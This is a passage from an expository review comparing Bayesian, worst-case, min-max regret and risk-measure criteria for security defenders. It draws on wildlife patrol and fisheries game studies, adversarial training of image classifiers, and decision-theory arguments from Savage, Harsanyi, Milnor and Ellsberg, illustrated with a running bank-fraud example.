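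*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, by Xu, Perrault and colleagues, extends the approach to patrols planned over several months, using an algorithm called MIRROR. The order of patrols matters because they change what poachers do next. In seven years of records from the same park, detected poaching in a cell was lower after more patrolling there and higher after more patrolling in neighbouring cells. Some poachers seem to have moved rather than stopped.

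MIRROR treats the problem as a zero-sum game between a planner, who picks patrol policies, and nature, which picks how attractive each cell is to poachers within a given interval. Nature's payoff is the planner's regret. Both players start with a few options. At each step the algorithm solves the game over their current options, then trains a new policy for the planner and new attractiveness values for nature, each the best reply it can find. It learns nature's values together with the best policy under them, because the regret depends on both.

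In simulations with 25 to 100 cells, MIRROR's largest regret was lower than that of any other method in every setting. Xu and colleagues compared it with random patrols, a policy that assumed the middle of each interval, and two robust learning methods, one of which maximised the worst-case reward. As the planning period grew from five to ten steps, the regret of the other methods rose steeply, while MIRROR's rose only a little. The largest cases took hours to run, which is acceptable for patrols planned once a month. Xu and colleagues again scored the methods on the quantity MIRROR optimises. They also estimated the best possible result from the policies the methods had found, so the true regrets may be somewhat higher.

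### More weight on bad outcomes

A fourth approach comes from finance and uses a risk measure, which replaces the average of the possible costs with a figure that counts bad outcomes more heavily. This makes little difference to a bank whose 100 attackers are drawn independently from a known mix, because chance in the types then barely affects the day's cost. It matters when the same uncertainty affects all the attackers, for example when there is a 90% chance that all of the day's attackers are thieves and a 10% chance that all are burst attackers.

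One common measure is the conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. If $\alpha$ is one half, burst days make up a fifth of the worst half and thief days make up the rest, so the bank acts as if the chance of burst attackers were 0.2. In general, that chance is $0.1/\alpha$. When $\alpha$ falls below one quarter, it exceeds 0.4 and the rule jumps from $b=0$ to $b=0.6$, as it did with a range of priors.

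The entropic measure moves gradually. For a risk parameter $\theta>0$ it is

$$\frac1\theta\ln\sum_i p_i\,e^{\theta L_i(\pi)}\;=\;\max_{p'}\Big[\sum_i p'_i\,L_i(\pi)-\frac1\theta\sum_i p'_i\ln\frac{p'_i}{p_i}\Big].$$

The right-hand side is a softer version of the range of priors. It allows every prior $p'$, but the second term subtracts more the further $p'$ lies from the estimate $p$. The measure is close to the expected cost when $\theta$ is close to zero, and close to the worst case when $\theta$ is very large. With $\theta=0.001$, each extra 1,000 of cost multiplies an outcome's weight by about 2.7.

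In the payments example the minimum is at

$$b=0.6-\frac{\ln 6}{5000\,\theta},$$

or at $b=0$ if $\theta$ is below about 0.0006. For $\theta=0.001$ this gives $b\approx0.24$, an expected cost of 3,462 and a worst case of 5,075. At this rule, the reweighted chance of burst attackers is exactly 0.4. The same is true of the cap of 5,000, in the sense that $b=4/15$ is one of the many Bayesian rules that tie at $q=0.4$. Both methods move the prior to the point of indifference, and the cap or the parameter then picks one of the tied rules.

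The best $b$ under the entropic measure depends on the size of the costs. If the bank had twice as many customers and attackers and kept $\theta=0.001$, it would set $b\approx0.42$. Under the conditional value at risk, $b$ would stay the same, because doubling every cost doubles the measure.

*Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (Loizou, 2015) combines a risk measure with a set of priors. Players know only that the payoffs follow some distribution in a set, and each evaluates its conditional value at risk under the worst distribution in that set. With suitable sets and risk levels, the model reduces to an ordinary game with known payoffs, to a Bayesian game without private information, or to the worst-case games of Aghassi and Bertsimas. A player has to supply both the set and the risk level.

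Attackers can be averse to risk too. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) studies games in which neither side knows the state of the environment when it chooses, such as where the elephants will be, and each side applies its own risk measure to its payoff. A risk-averse poacher may then strictly prefer to divide his snares between two places, so the defender can no longer find the attacker's reply by comparing single targets. Sinha proved that even getting within a fixed small distance of the defender's best commitment is NP-hard.

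Some risk measures also undermine a standard assumption of these models, that an attacker who is indifferent between options picks the one best for the defender. The usual justification is that the defender can make the attacker strictly prefer that option by changing its strategy very slightly. Sinha gives games in which no small change does this when the attacker uses a measure such as conditional value at risk. The justification holds for the entropic measure, provided the attacks the attacker might randomize between have sufficiently distinct payoffs.

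Sinha tested the entropic version on 1,592 GPS positions of collared elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, grouped into ten targets for two patrols. As the simulated poachers became more averse to risk, they spread their attacks over more targets, and the patrols concentrated on the places elephants visited most. Sinha computed strategies from the first 70% of the positions and tested them on the rest. Strategies that allowed for risk did essentially no worse than those that ignored it. Allowing for risk helped most when each patrol could guard only one target and poachers were strongly averse to risk, and hardly at all when the patrols could cover up to seven targets between them. The simulated poachers followed the model exactly, so the gain is unknown for parks where poachers behave differently.

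### What the defender has to supply

All the criteria require the list of attacker types, their gains and the cost of false alarms. They differ in what else they require, and in the payments example this difference determines the value of $b$.

| Criterion | Further input | $b$ | All thieves | All burst attackers | Expected cost at $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | prior | 0 | 2,800 | 5,800 | 3,100 |
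| Range of priors, upper end below 0.4 | prior and radius | 0 | 2,800 | 5,800 | 3,100 |
| Entropic, $\theta=0.001$ | prior and risk parameter | 0.24 | 3,283 | 5,075 | 3,462 |
| Cap of 5,000 | prior and cap | 0.27 | 3,333 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Min-max regret | none | 0.52 | 3,840 | 4,240 | 3,880 |
| Range of priors, upper end above 0.4 | prior and radius | 0.6 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Min-max | none | 0.6 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

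An intermediate rule never costs the bank the least for the actual mix, except at $q=0.4$, where all the rules tie. The Bayesian rule costs less below 0.4, and the min-max rule costs less above it. But an intermediate rule loses the bank less than choosing the wrong one of those two would.

The main objection to the compromises is that someone has to choose the extra number, which takes the judgement the defender was trying to avoid. A Bayesian bank has to decide whether $q$ is above or below 0.4. A bank with a range of priors has to decide whether the upper end of its range is above or below 0.4, which is about as hard. The risk parameter is harder still to choose, because few people have a sense of whether $\theta$ should be 0.0005 or 0.002, and in the example the first leaves bursts unguarded while the second flags 42% of them. A cap is the easiest of the three to discuss, since managers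 have views about how much they can afford to lose in a day. Min-max regret needs no extra number, but the insiders and the rejected filter show that its result depends on which types and options the defender lists, so it still requires judgement.

Ananthanarayanan and Kroer suggest centring the set on the attackers observed so far, and the bank can then choose a radius that covers the sampling error. If the bank identifies six attackers and all six are thieves, it can already reject a burst-attacker share of 0.4 or more at the 95% level, since the chance of seeing no burst attacker among six would be under 5%. But this radius covers only sampling error, not thieves who take up bursts after the bank has counted them. If more than a third of them might, the bank needs a wider range than its records can justify.

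## Which objective did better when both were tested?

In the payments example, the Bayesian rule costs less than the min-max rule whenever the true share of burst attackers is below 0.4. We chose that share ourselves, but a real defender has to estimate it from what attackers have done so far, so a fair test has to include the estimation as well as the rule. Researchers have run tests of this kind with people who played thieves or poachers for money, with simulated fishing boats and with image classifiers. Only one of the experiments with human players tested both an average over types and a worst case over types against the same kind of opponent.

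### Fitted models against robust rules

Researchers had earlier asked whether defenders should model attackers at all. The robust method of Pita and colleagues needs no model of attacker behaviour. It limits the defender's extra loss to a multiple $\beta$ of what an attacker gives up by straying from their best option. In tests on more than 100 payoff tables, it beat a rule that used a fitted quantal response model, even when the researchers had plenty of data to fit the model.

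Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that the model was at fault rather than modelling itself. Quantal response assumes that people compare expected gains. They replaced the expected gain with a weighted sum of what players see on the screen: the chance $x_t$ that a guard covers target $t$, the reward $R_t$ for success and the (negative) penalty $P_t$ for failure. The probability that a player attacks target $t$ is then

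$$q_t(w\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,w_1x_t+w_2R_t+w_3P_t}}{\sum_s e^{\,w_1x_s+w_2R_s+w_3P_s}}.$$

This model is called SUQR, for subjective utility quantal response. Its weights, estimated from 33 people who played ten games each, were −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. With these weights, ten percentage points of extra coverage deterred a player as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. On 100 other payoff tables, SUQR's predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51% of cases, against 8% for the older model.

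In the main experiment, 547 people played 11,102 games. Most games had eight targets and three guards, and the same people played against both rules on 22 payoff tables. The table shows the number of payoff tables on which one rule gave the defender a significantly better average result.

| Players and game | Fitted model better | No clear difference | Robust rule better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
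| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, and the model they faced still used weights fitted to the online workers' choices. The model's lead shrank when the players or the game changed, and it recovered after the researchers fitted new weights to 388 choices from the larger game. Part of the drop with the experts may be due to sample size, because only 27 of them played, compared with at least 45 online workers. Nguyen and colleagues also picked 22 payoff tables on which the competing rules recommended noticeably different defences, which makes clear results more likely.

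They also gave the robust rule the same information by putting the fitted weights into it and using the model to choose $\beta$. The fitted model then won on five payoff tables and lost on three. Most of its earlier lead therefore came from information about how people choose, which a robust rule can also use.

This experiment tests modelling in general. All players share one set of weights, so there is no prior over types, and a bank can't use the result to decide whether to average over thieves and burst attackers or guard against the worse of them.

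### Evidence that attackers differ

Bayesian SUQR gives each attacker type its own SUQR weights and puts a prior over the types, which differ in how they weigh risk and reward rather than in what they gain. Yang, Ford and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers*, built a patrol planner called PAWS on this model. They fitted separate weights to each of about 760 people who had played 25 to 30 games each. On average, the individual weights made a player's choices 1.7 times as likely as a single set of weights for everyone did, and this held in cross-validation, on choices the model had not been fitted to. The fitted weights roughly followed bell-shaped curves.

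The result shows that people differ, but the researchers knew who made each choice. Rangers usually find a snare without the poacher who set it. Yang and colleagues' method combines these anonymous records with the few cases in which a captured poacher confesses where his snares are. A defender who can't link attacks to people gains less from knowing that individuals are predictable, because the defender never knows who will attack next.

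### A system whose designers refused a prior

In the same year, Haskell, Kar and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Protection of Fisheries with COmPASS*, faced this problem with the US Coast Guard, which patrols the Gulf of Mexico against small boats that cross from Mexico to fish illegally. They wrote down both objectives. Let $U_t(x)$ be the defender's expected result if a boat goes to cell $t$ under patrol plan $x$. With a prior $F$ over the weights $w$, the Bayesian problem is

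$$\max_x\int\Big[\sum_t U_t(x)\,q_t(w\mid x)\Big]F(dw),$$

and with an uncertainty set $W$ in place of the prior, the worst-case problem is

$$\max_x\ \min_{w\in W}\ \sum_t U_t(x)\,q_t(w\mid x).$$

Haskell and colleagues rejected the Bayesian version because they had too few sightings to justify any distribution over the boats' weights. Updating a prior would need a lot of data, and the patrols would have to run while the data came in. The integral in the Bayesian objective also made the problem slow to solve.

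Their system, COmPASS, builds the set from the sightings instead. For each boat that the Coast Guard observes, it finds the weights that make that boat's choice of cell most likely. Each estimate is a point in three-dimensional space. COmPASS takes the most recent estimates and keeps only those at the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If it didn't drop old sightings, the set would keep growing and the patrols would become more and more cautious.

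The guarantee covers only these corners, and a boat whose weights lie between two corners can do more harm than a boat at either one. For example, if one corner describes crews that fish close to the border and another describes crews that go far out, a crew with weights in between may prefer the middle distance. A patrol that splits its time between the two extremes would leave that area unguarded.

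Haskell and colleagues simulated patrols on a grid of 625 cells, using real data on fish and about 30 sightings in each three-month round. They compared COmPASS with maximin, which uses no model of behaviour, and with a single-type SUQR whose weights came from the online experiments and stayed fixed. COmPASS did best with 10, 30 and 50 hours of boat time, and the single-type rule did worst.

However, the simulations scored each rule by its worst-case expected result over all the types of boat. COmPASS chooses its patrols to maximise nearly the same quantity, so it should win almost by construction. The comparison with ARROW in wildlife patrols had the same weakness. The simulations also left out the Bayesian problem that Haskell and colleagues had written down and rejected, so they don't show how much refusing to use a prior helped or hurt.

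### Five rounds against human players

Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) compared the two objectives directly in *A Game of Thrones*. Online participants played poachers who place one snare on a map of 25 cells, with 96 animals and nine rangers who each guard one cell. The map showed each cell's reward, penalty and chance of meeting a ranger. The researchers used four animal layouts, one with most animals near the centre, one with most near the edges, and two random ones. About 38 people completed all five rounds for each rule and layout, over an average of 2.3 weeks.

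In round one every group faced the maximin patrol. Afterwards the researchers fitted a model to the group's choices, computed a new patrol and invited the same people back. The competing rules were:

- SUQR with one type for everybody;
- Bayesian SUQR, which fits a type to each observed attack and maximises the average result over them;
- Robust SUQR, the COmPASS approach, which maximises the result against the worst type seen so far;
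- maximin in every round.

Before round two, the fitting gave coverage an implausible positive weight, 2.9 on the central layout and 1.4 on the edge layout, as if rangers attracted poachers. Kar and colleagues proved that the best patrol against such a poacher never randomises, so it always leaves some cells unprotected. They corrected the model by allowing for people misjudging probabilities, and found that players treated low and medium chances of meeting a ranger as lower than they were, and high chances as higher. All three fitted rules included this correction and a term for the distance a poacher has to walk.

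Even so, each of them did significantly worse than maximin in round two. On the edge layout, the single-type rule gave the defender an average of −5.26, compared with −0.18 for maximin. It then recovered, and on the central layout it beat maximin from round three on and had made up its early loss by the end of round five. Robust SUQR beat maximin in rounds four and five on the central layout but never made up its loss. Bayesian SUQR, the version on which PAWS was first built, did worst over the five rounds on both layouts.

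The Bayesian objective, which averages over attacker types, did worse than the min-max objective, which guards against the worst type. For most of the experiment, both did worse than the rule that ignored the data. After one round of data, the min-max rule had a poor set of types to guard against.

Kar and colleagues attribute the early losses to a lack of variety in the data. A single patrol plan exposes poachers to only a few combinations of coverage, animals and distance. The model fits how people respond to those combinations, and the optimiser then picks a patrol with combinations nobody has faced. A hundred more players in round one would have produced more choices among the same few combinations. The number of coverage levels players had seen grew in rounds three to five, and the single-type rule improved at about the same time. Nguyen and colleagues fitted their weights to ten games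 with different payoffs and defences, which probably explains why their weight on coverage had the right sign.

The poachers also reacted to their own successes and failures, which none of the three fitted models allowed for. Of those who succeeded in one round, 75% attacked a similar cell in the next, compared with 52% of those who failed. Kar and colleagues built this into their own model, SHARP, which raises the predicted appeal of cells like those where poachers have succeeded. It scales this adjustment by 1/4 after round one and by 1 after round four, because early data give little information about most of the map. SHARP scored −0.10 in round two on the edge layout and beat all the other rules in every round. A version without the scaling did worse. SHARP assumes all poachers are of one type, so its success doesn't favour either objective, but it does support giving early data little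 weight.

The failure of Bayesian SUQR is weaker evidence against priors than it looks. The rule estimates up to six weights for each poacher from that poacher's choice of one cell. The best-fitting weights will often describe someone who was almost certain to choose that cell, so averaging over them isn't the same as averaging over the population. Robust SUQR has the same input, but its extra caution may have partly made up for this.

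In a workshop version of the study, *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, Kar and colleagues tried a more standard method. They assigned a probability to each of a fixed list of possible weights and updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every attack. On the recorded choices, this predicted round two significantly better than the usual fitting on four of the six data sets, and about equally well in later rounds. They didn't use it to plan patrols against live players, so a proper prior over types still hasn't been tested that way.

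The journal version, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), adds a test with wildlife security experts at Bukit Barisan Seletan National Park in Indonesia, and SHARP again did better than the competing models. These experts were also playing a game, and the study did not test which rule catches more poachers on the park's real patrols.

### Classifiers with a prior over attackers

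Statisticians have carried the Bayesian approach over to learned classifiers under the name of adversarial risk analysis. The defender puts probabilities on the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, simulates what such attackers would do, and then makes the best decision against the simulated behaviour. Unlike in a game, the attacker doesn't have to know the defender's beliefs. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*, apply this to cases such as malware, where the program that reaches the detector may be a disguised version of another. When the classifier receives a case $x'$, it proceeds as follows:

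1. Draw an attacker at random from the defender's beliefs, and an original case $x$ from the data.
2. Work out how that attacker would alter $x$.
3. Keep $x$ if the altered version is close to $x'$, and repeat many times.
4. Classify each of the originals it has kept, and choose the label with the highest expected value over all of them.

In the payments example, under the Bayesian rule at $q=0.1$, 80 of the 9,480 payments that look ordinary are disguised thefts. That is about 0.8%, too few to make flagging all the ordinary-looking payments worthwhile.

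The simulation is slow when the data have many features, so Gallego and colleagues offer a second version that accounts for the attacker during training. It resembles adversarial training, the standard worst-case method, in which the learner repeatedly alters its training examples to make the classifier fail and then trains on the altered examples. Adversarial training uses the most damaging alteration within a fixed limit, whereas the Bayesian version uses the alteration made by an attacker drawn from the defender's beliefs, who may be weak, badly informed or interested in causing only some of the errors.

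Gallego and colleagues conclude that their method makes statistical classifiers more robust to attack. But results on simulated attacks depend on who designs the attacks. The Bayesian classifier has an advantage if the simulated attackers resemble the defender's prior, while adversarial training has one if they search for the most damaging change within the limit. *A Behavioral Approach to Repeated Bayesian Security Games* (Caballero, Cooley and colleagues, 2024) applies adversarial risk analysis to repeated games against an attacker who learns from experience. It also relies on computer simulation, in this case of a defence problem.

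### Average or worst kind of perturbation

Researchers on image classifiers have compared averaging with worst-case training more directly, because they can generate as many attacks as they need. In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train against several kinds of perturbation at once. Suppose there are $k$ kinds, and $\ell_j(x)$ is the classifier's loss on image $x$ after the most damaging change of kind $j$. The objectives, averaged over the training images, are

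$$\text{AVG: }\ \frac1k\sum_j \ell_j(x)\qquad\qquad\text{MAX: }\ \max_j\ \ell_j(x).$$

AVG is a Bayesian defence that gives every kind of attack equal probability. MAX is stricter than a min-max defence over attacker types, because it takes the worst kind of attack separately for each image. It assumes the attacker can try every kind on each image and keep whichever works.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two objectives on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It used four kinds of attack: changes limited in total across the image, changes limited at each pixel, small shifts in pixel positions, and changes of colour. Its "union" accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all four.

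| Training | Unaltered images | Average over four attacks | Union of four attacks | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 52 |
| MAX | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61 |
| One random kind per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13 |

MAX scores 3.5 points lower than AVG on unaltered images and 7 points higher against an attacker who tries all four kinds of attack. If all errors matter equally, MAX is better when such attackers produce more than about a third of the images. If fewer than 1% of images are attacks, AVG would therefore be better unless missing an attack is much worse than other errors. If attackers pick one of the four kinds at random, AVG is slightly better however many attacks there are.

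Dai and colleagues also show that training can fail badly against a kind of attack it leaves out. A classifier they trained only against attacks with limited total change got 70% of images attacked that way right, but only 2% of images with shifted pixels. Adding a penalty for large changes in the classifier's output raised accuracy on the shifted-pixel images to 48% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than two points.

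Their main concern is a defender who learns of new attacks one at a time. When they updated a classifier using only the newest attack, it lost much of its resistance to older ones. After an update against per-pixel changes, accuracy on shifted pixels fell from 55% to 11%. The bank that kept adjusting to its latest fraud records made the same mistake. Their remedy combines the penalty with updates that sample old and new attacks in proportion to the classifier's current error on each. On CIFAR-10 this reached 58.9% on average and 34.9% on the union in 27 hours. The average was higher than that of either AVG or MAX, and the union accuracy fell between theirs. On two other image collections, training on all the attacks from the start worked better.

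Later studies mostly try to raise the worst-case figure. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trained against 21 attacks and measured how training on one changes accuracy on the others. Training against small pixel changes helped with most "semantic" attacks, which change the look of the scene, but training against most semantic attacks reduced resistance to pixel changes. A prior that shifts weight to semantic attacks can therefore weaken the defence against pixel changes by more than the shift in weight alone would suggest.

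*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to a suitable mixture of several specialised networks. On CIFAR-100, its union accuracy over three kinds of pixel change was 18.2%, compared with 15.9% and 15.2% for two earlier methods. It also did better on unaltered images and on each kind of change separately. Better architecture can therefore improve the average and the worst case together, although about four in five images are still misclassified under at least one attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review and testing tool, ranks this weakness among the field's main gaps. It cites a benchmark by Dai and others, covering 16 models, nine kinds of attack and 20 attack strengths, in which models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the attack.

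In some comparisons, training for the worst case worsens typical performance only slightly. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compares training on uniformly drawn examples with training on hard cases, in tasks such as estimating a pose. Training on hard cases reduced the largest error found by the strongest adversary by factors of 1.6 to 2.9 over four tasks, although the smallest of these gains was not statistically significant. On the pose task, the worst error fell by 35 cm while the median error rose by 1.1 cm. Training on hard cases also gave a lower average worst-case error than training with the entropic measure or the conditional value at risk, two compromises that put extra weight on bad outcomes. Hard cases in these tasks need not come from an opponent, so a user who cares about typical performance would accept the trade only because the median error rises so little.

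*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reprints a 2022 paper that calls adversarial training overly conservative. The paper proposes weakening the guarantee to probabilistic robustness, which requires a classifier to withstand most perturbations within the limit instead of all. Training then takes considerably less computation. The proposal suits random disturbances better than attackers, who look for the few perturbations that the classifier isn't required to withstand.

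### What nobody has tested

Real patrols have used both objectives. Rangers in Uganda tried PAWS, which uses a distribution over poachers, in April 2014, and the Coast Guard has used a robust system to protect fisheries. The two patrols worked in different places against different offenders, so the results of one can't be used to judge the other. None of the studies above randomly assigned real defenders to a Bayesian or a min-max rule and then counted their losses.

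Even the laboratory comparison is incomplete. A complete one would test both rules on the same attack records, use a reasonably estimated prior, and report scores for both the average and the worst type. COmPASS lacks the Bayesian rule and the average score, while the poaching game has both rules but a poor estimate of the types.

If the bank ran a field trial with its Bayesian rule on half of its customers and the min-max rule on the other half, thieves who can send bursts would move to the Bayesian half, where they would earn 50 instead of 20. Losses in that half would then be higher than if the whole bank used the Bayesian rule, so the trial would overstate the benefit of guarding B. The bank could avoid this by switching the rule for all customers every few weeks, in random order, provided that attackers react within that time.

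The result also depends on the mix of attackers. If one attacker in ten is a burst attacker throughout the trial, the Bayesian rule will cost 900 a day less, and the trial will give no information about days that cost 5,800. To observe such days, the bank would have to run the trial long enough to include a shift in the mix, or hire testers to act as burst attackers. The testers could confirm what such a day costs, but not how often it will happen.

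## Is it rational to guard against the worst type when one has beliefs about the odds?

A trial can show that a day of burst attackers costs the bank 5,800 under its Bayesian rule, but not whether the bank should pay 900 a day to guard against such days when it believes they are rare. Decision theorists have argued about this since the 1950s. Some hold that a rational agent weighs every outcome by its probability, even if that probability is only a judgement. Others think it reasonable to treat unknown odds differently from known ones.

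### Savage's case for a single prior

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, started from seven postulates about how a rational person ranks acts. Anyone whose rankings satisfy all seven behaves as if they had one probability for each event and one number, the utility, for how good each outcome is, and chose the act with the highest expected utility. The probabilities are personal, and an observer could work them out from the person's choices even if they are not based on data.

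The best known of the postulates is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same result whenever an event doesn't happen, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it does. Suppose two filters cost the bank the same on days when it faces thieves, but on days when it faces burst attackers one costs 3,000 and the other 4,000. By this principle, the bank should prefer the first. A min-max bank does prefer it if both filters cost 2,000 against thieves, but is indifferent if both cost 4,500, because thieves are then the worst case for either filter.

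Looking at one decision will not usually expose a min-max bank, since flagging A and B with $a=0.8$ and $b=0.6$ is also the Bayesian choice for any $q$ from 0.4 to 0.9. The trouble comes with several decisions about the same attackers. Suppose the bank has a second division that faces 100 attacks a day from the same mix of types. There, flagging every A costs 7,000 in false alarms and flagging every B costs 1,000. The min-max rule is again $a=0.8$ and $b=0.6$, but a Bayesian would choose it in this division only if $q$ lay between 0.2 and 0.3. No single $q$ supports the rules in both divisions, and the bank pays for that:

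| Change from the min-max rules | Effect on daily cost if all are thieves | Effect on daily cost if all are burst attackers |
|---|---|---|
| First division lowers $b$ from 0.6 to 0.4 | −400 | +600 |
| Second division lowers $a$ from 0.8 to 0.7 | +300 | −700 |
| Both changes | −100 | −100 |

Together, the two changes save 100 a day whatever the mix of attackers. So the pair of rules is inadmissible, even though each division has the best guarantee it can get on its own. The bank could avoid the waste by applying min-max to the combined cost of both divisions, but it would then have to treat all its decisions about these attackers as one problem. A bank that uses one prior everywhere can decide each case separately.

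In a 1971 preface, Savage wrote that careful study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, and he listed minimax rules among the statistical devices he considered ill-founded. He had changed his mind since the first edition of the book, which promised to justify such devices from personal probability. He now called that promise rash and unfulfilled.

### Harsanyi's traveller

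Harsanyi (1975) writes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that most theorists favoured maximin or something like it from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until they noticed what it recommends in practice. He was reviewing a book by the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people would follow maximin if they chose their society's institutions without knowing their own place in it.

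Harsanyi describes a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires taking a plane. At worst, choosing New York means having a poor job, while choosing Chicago could mean dying in a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires the New York job, however unlikely a crash and however good the Chicago job, and by the same reasoning nobody should ever cross a street.

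Expected utility gives a more sensible answer. If the Chicago job scores 100, death 0 and the New York job 90, flying is better as long as the risk of a crash is below one in ten. Even someone who scores the New York job at 99.99 should fly if the risk is below one in 10,000.

Harsanyi objects that maximin lets behaviour depend entirely on an unlikely event, no matter how small its probability. The min-max bank has this fault. If only one attacker in a thousand were a burst attacker, it would still raise 240 false alarms a day on B and pay about 1,200 a day more than the Bayesian bank. Harsanyi concedes that maximin gives reasonable advice, but only when its choice has nearly as high an expected utility as the best one. For the bank, that holds when $q$ is in or close to the range from 0.4 to 0.9.

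The worst case here happens by chance, not because someone is trying to harm the traveller. The example is limited, though, because airlines' accident rates are well known, and Wald recommended minimax for cases in which no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it.

### Choosing with no odds at all

A defender that faces an entirely new kind of attack may feel unable to give any odds and look for a criterion that doesn't need them. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares four criteria by the requirements each one meets. They are equal odds for all types, Wald's worst-case criterion, Savage's regret criterion, and Leonid Hurwicz's proposal to average the best and worst cases with a weight that expresses the chooser's optimism.

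| Requirement | Equal odds | Worst case | Best and worst case averaged | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the others | meets | meets | meets | breaks |
| A cost that every rule incurs against one type doesn't matter | meets | breaks | breaks | meets |
| Listing the same type twice doesn't matter | breaks | meets | meets | meets |
| A coin toss between two equally good rules is no worse than either | meets | meets | breaks | meets |

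Regret breaks the first requirement in the case of the filter that the bank rejected. Min-max breaks the second requirement. Suppose that a day of thieves brought the bank an extra 3,000 in legal fees under every rule. The min-max bank would then lower $b$ from 0.6 to 0, although nothing it does about bursts can affect the fees.

No new criterion could meet every requirement, because the requirements conflict. Suppose one rule costs 3,000 against thieves and 5,000 against burst attackers, and another costs 4,000 against both. By the second requirement, the choice between them does not change if we subtract 3,000 from both rules' costs against thieves and 4,000 from their costs against burst attackers. The first rule then costs 0 against thieves and 1,000 against burst attackers, and the other costs 1,000 and 0. A bank with no information to distinguish the types must therefore be indifferent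 between the two rules.

The same steps make the bank indifferent between any two rules whose costs have the same total, which amounts to giving the types equal odds. But if the bank lists daytime thieves and night-time thieves separately, the totals become 11,000 and 12,000, and it now prefers the first rule even though its attackers haven't changed. In the payments example, equal odds on two types mean $q=0.5$, and the bank guards both A and B. With thieves listed twice, $q$ is one third and the bank no longer guards B.

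A bank with beliefs about the odds avoids this conflict because it has no reason to treat all types on its list alike. When it divides the thieves into two groups, it divides their probability between the groups. Milnor's result is a problem for defenders who say they have no idea of the odds, and a bank that has identified even a few dozen attackers has some idea.

### Ellsberg's urns

Most defenders have some idea of the odds but don't know them exactly. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) starts from a thought experiment about this situation that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. Urn A contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B contains 100 balls, red or black, in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't care which colour they bet on,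 but prefer to bet on urn A.

No single probability of drawing black from urn B is consistent with these choices. Someone who would rather bet on black from urn A than from urn B must think that black has a chance of less than one half in urn B. Red then has a chance of more than one half there, so this person should prefer betting on red from urn B to betting on red from urn A, but does not.

Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the person has too little information to form one prior for urn B, so they consider several priors possible and judge each bet by the prior that is worst for that bet. If the share of black balls could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour from urn B is worth $40 to a risk-neutral person, while a bet on urn A is worth $50.

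Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom. Suppose a person prefers one act to another. Independence requires that they still prefer the first when the same lottery, with known odds, may replace either act with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act is equally good in every state of the world. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mix of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.

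The weaker axiom allows people to value hedging. Someone who bets on urn B can toss a coin to choose the colour, and then wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. Under the weaker axiom, the coin toss can be worth $50 when a bet on either colour alone is worth $40, whereas under full independence it is worth no more than either bet. A bank hedges in the same way when it mixes a rule that does badly against thieves with one that does badly against burst attackers.

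Together with some standard axioms, these two hold exactly when the person has a utility function and a set of priors and ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. The proof gives each act a value, the utility of a sure outcome the person finds equally good. This value is a concave function of the act's results because mixing never hurts. For each act, a separating plane then gives a prior under which the act's expected utility equals its value and every other act's expected utility is at least that other act's value. These priors make up the set.

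This answers Harsanyi's example. A traveller who puts the risk of a crash between one in a hundred million and one in a million will take the plane, because a crash is very unlikely even under the worst prior in the set. But the axioms don't determine how large the set should be, and the bank's choice about B depends on its size.

### Refusing free information

In *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued that people who accept Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would find absurd. One of their examples uses an urn with 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on red or yellow wins with probability two thirds, while a bet on black or yellow might win with a probability of only one third. Someone who judges each bet by its worst prior plans to take the first.

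Now suppose this person learns, before betting, that the ball is not yellow. The first bet is now a bet on red, which may be impossible, and the second is a bet on black, which has a chance of at least one third. The person switches to the second bet. Anyone who foresees the switch would rather not learn whether the ball is yellow, even though the information is free.

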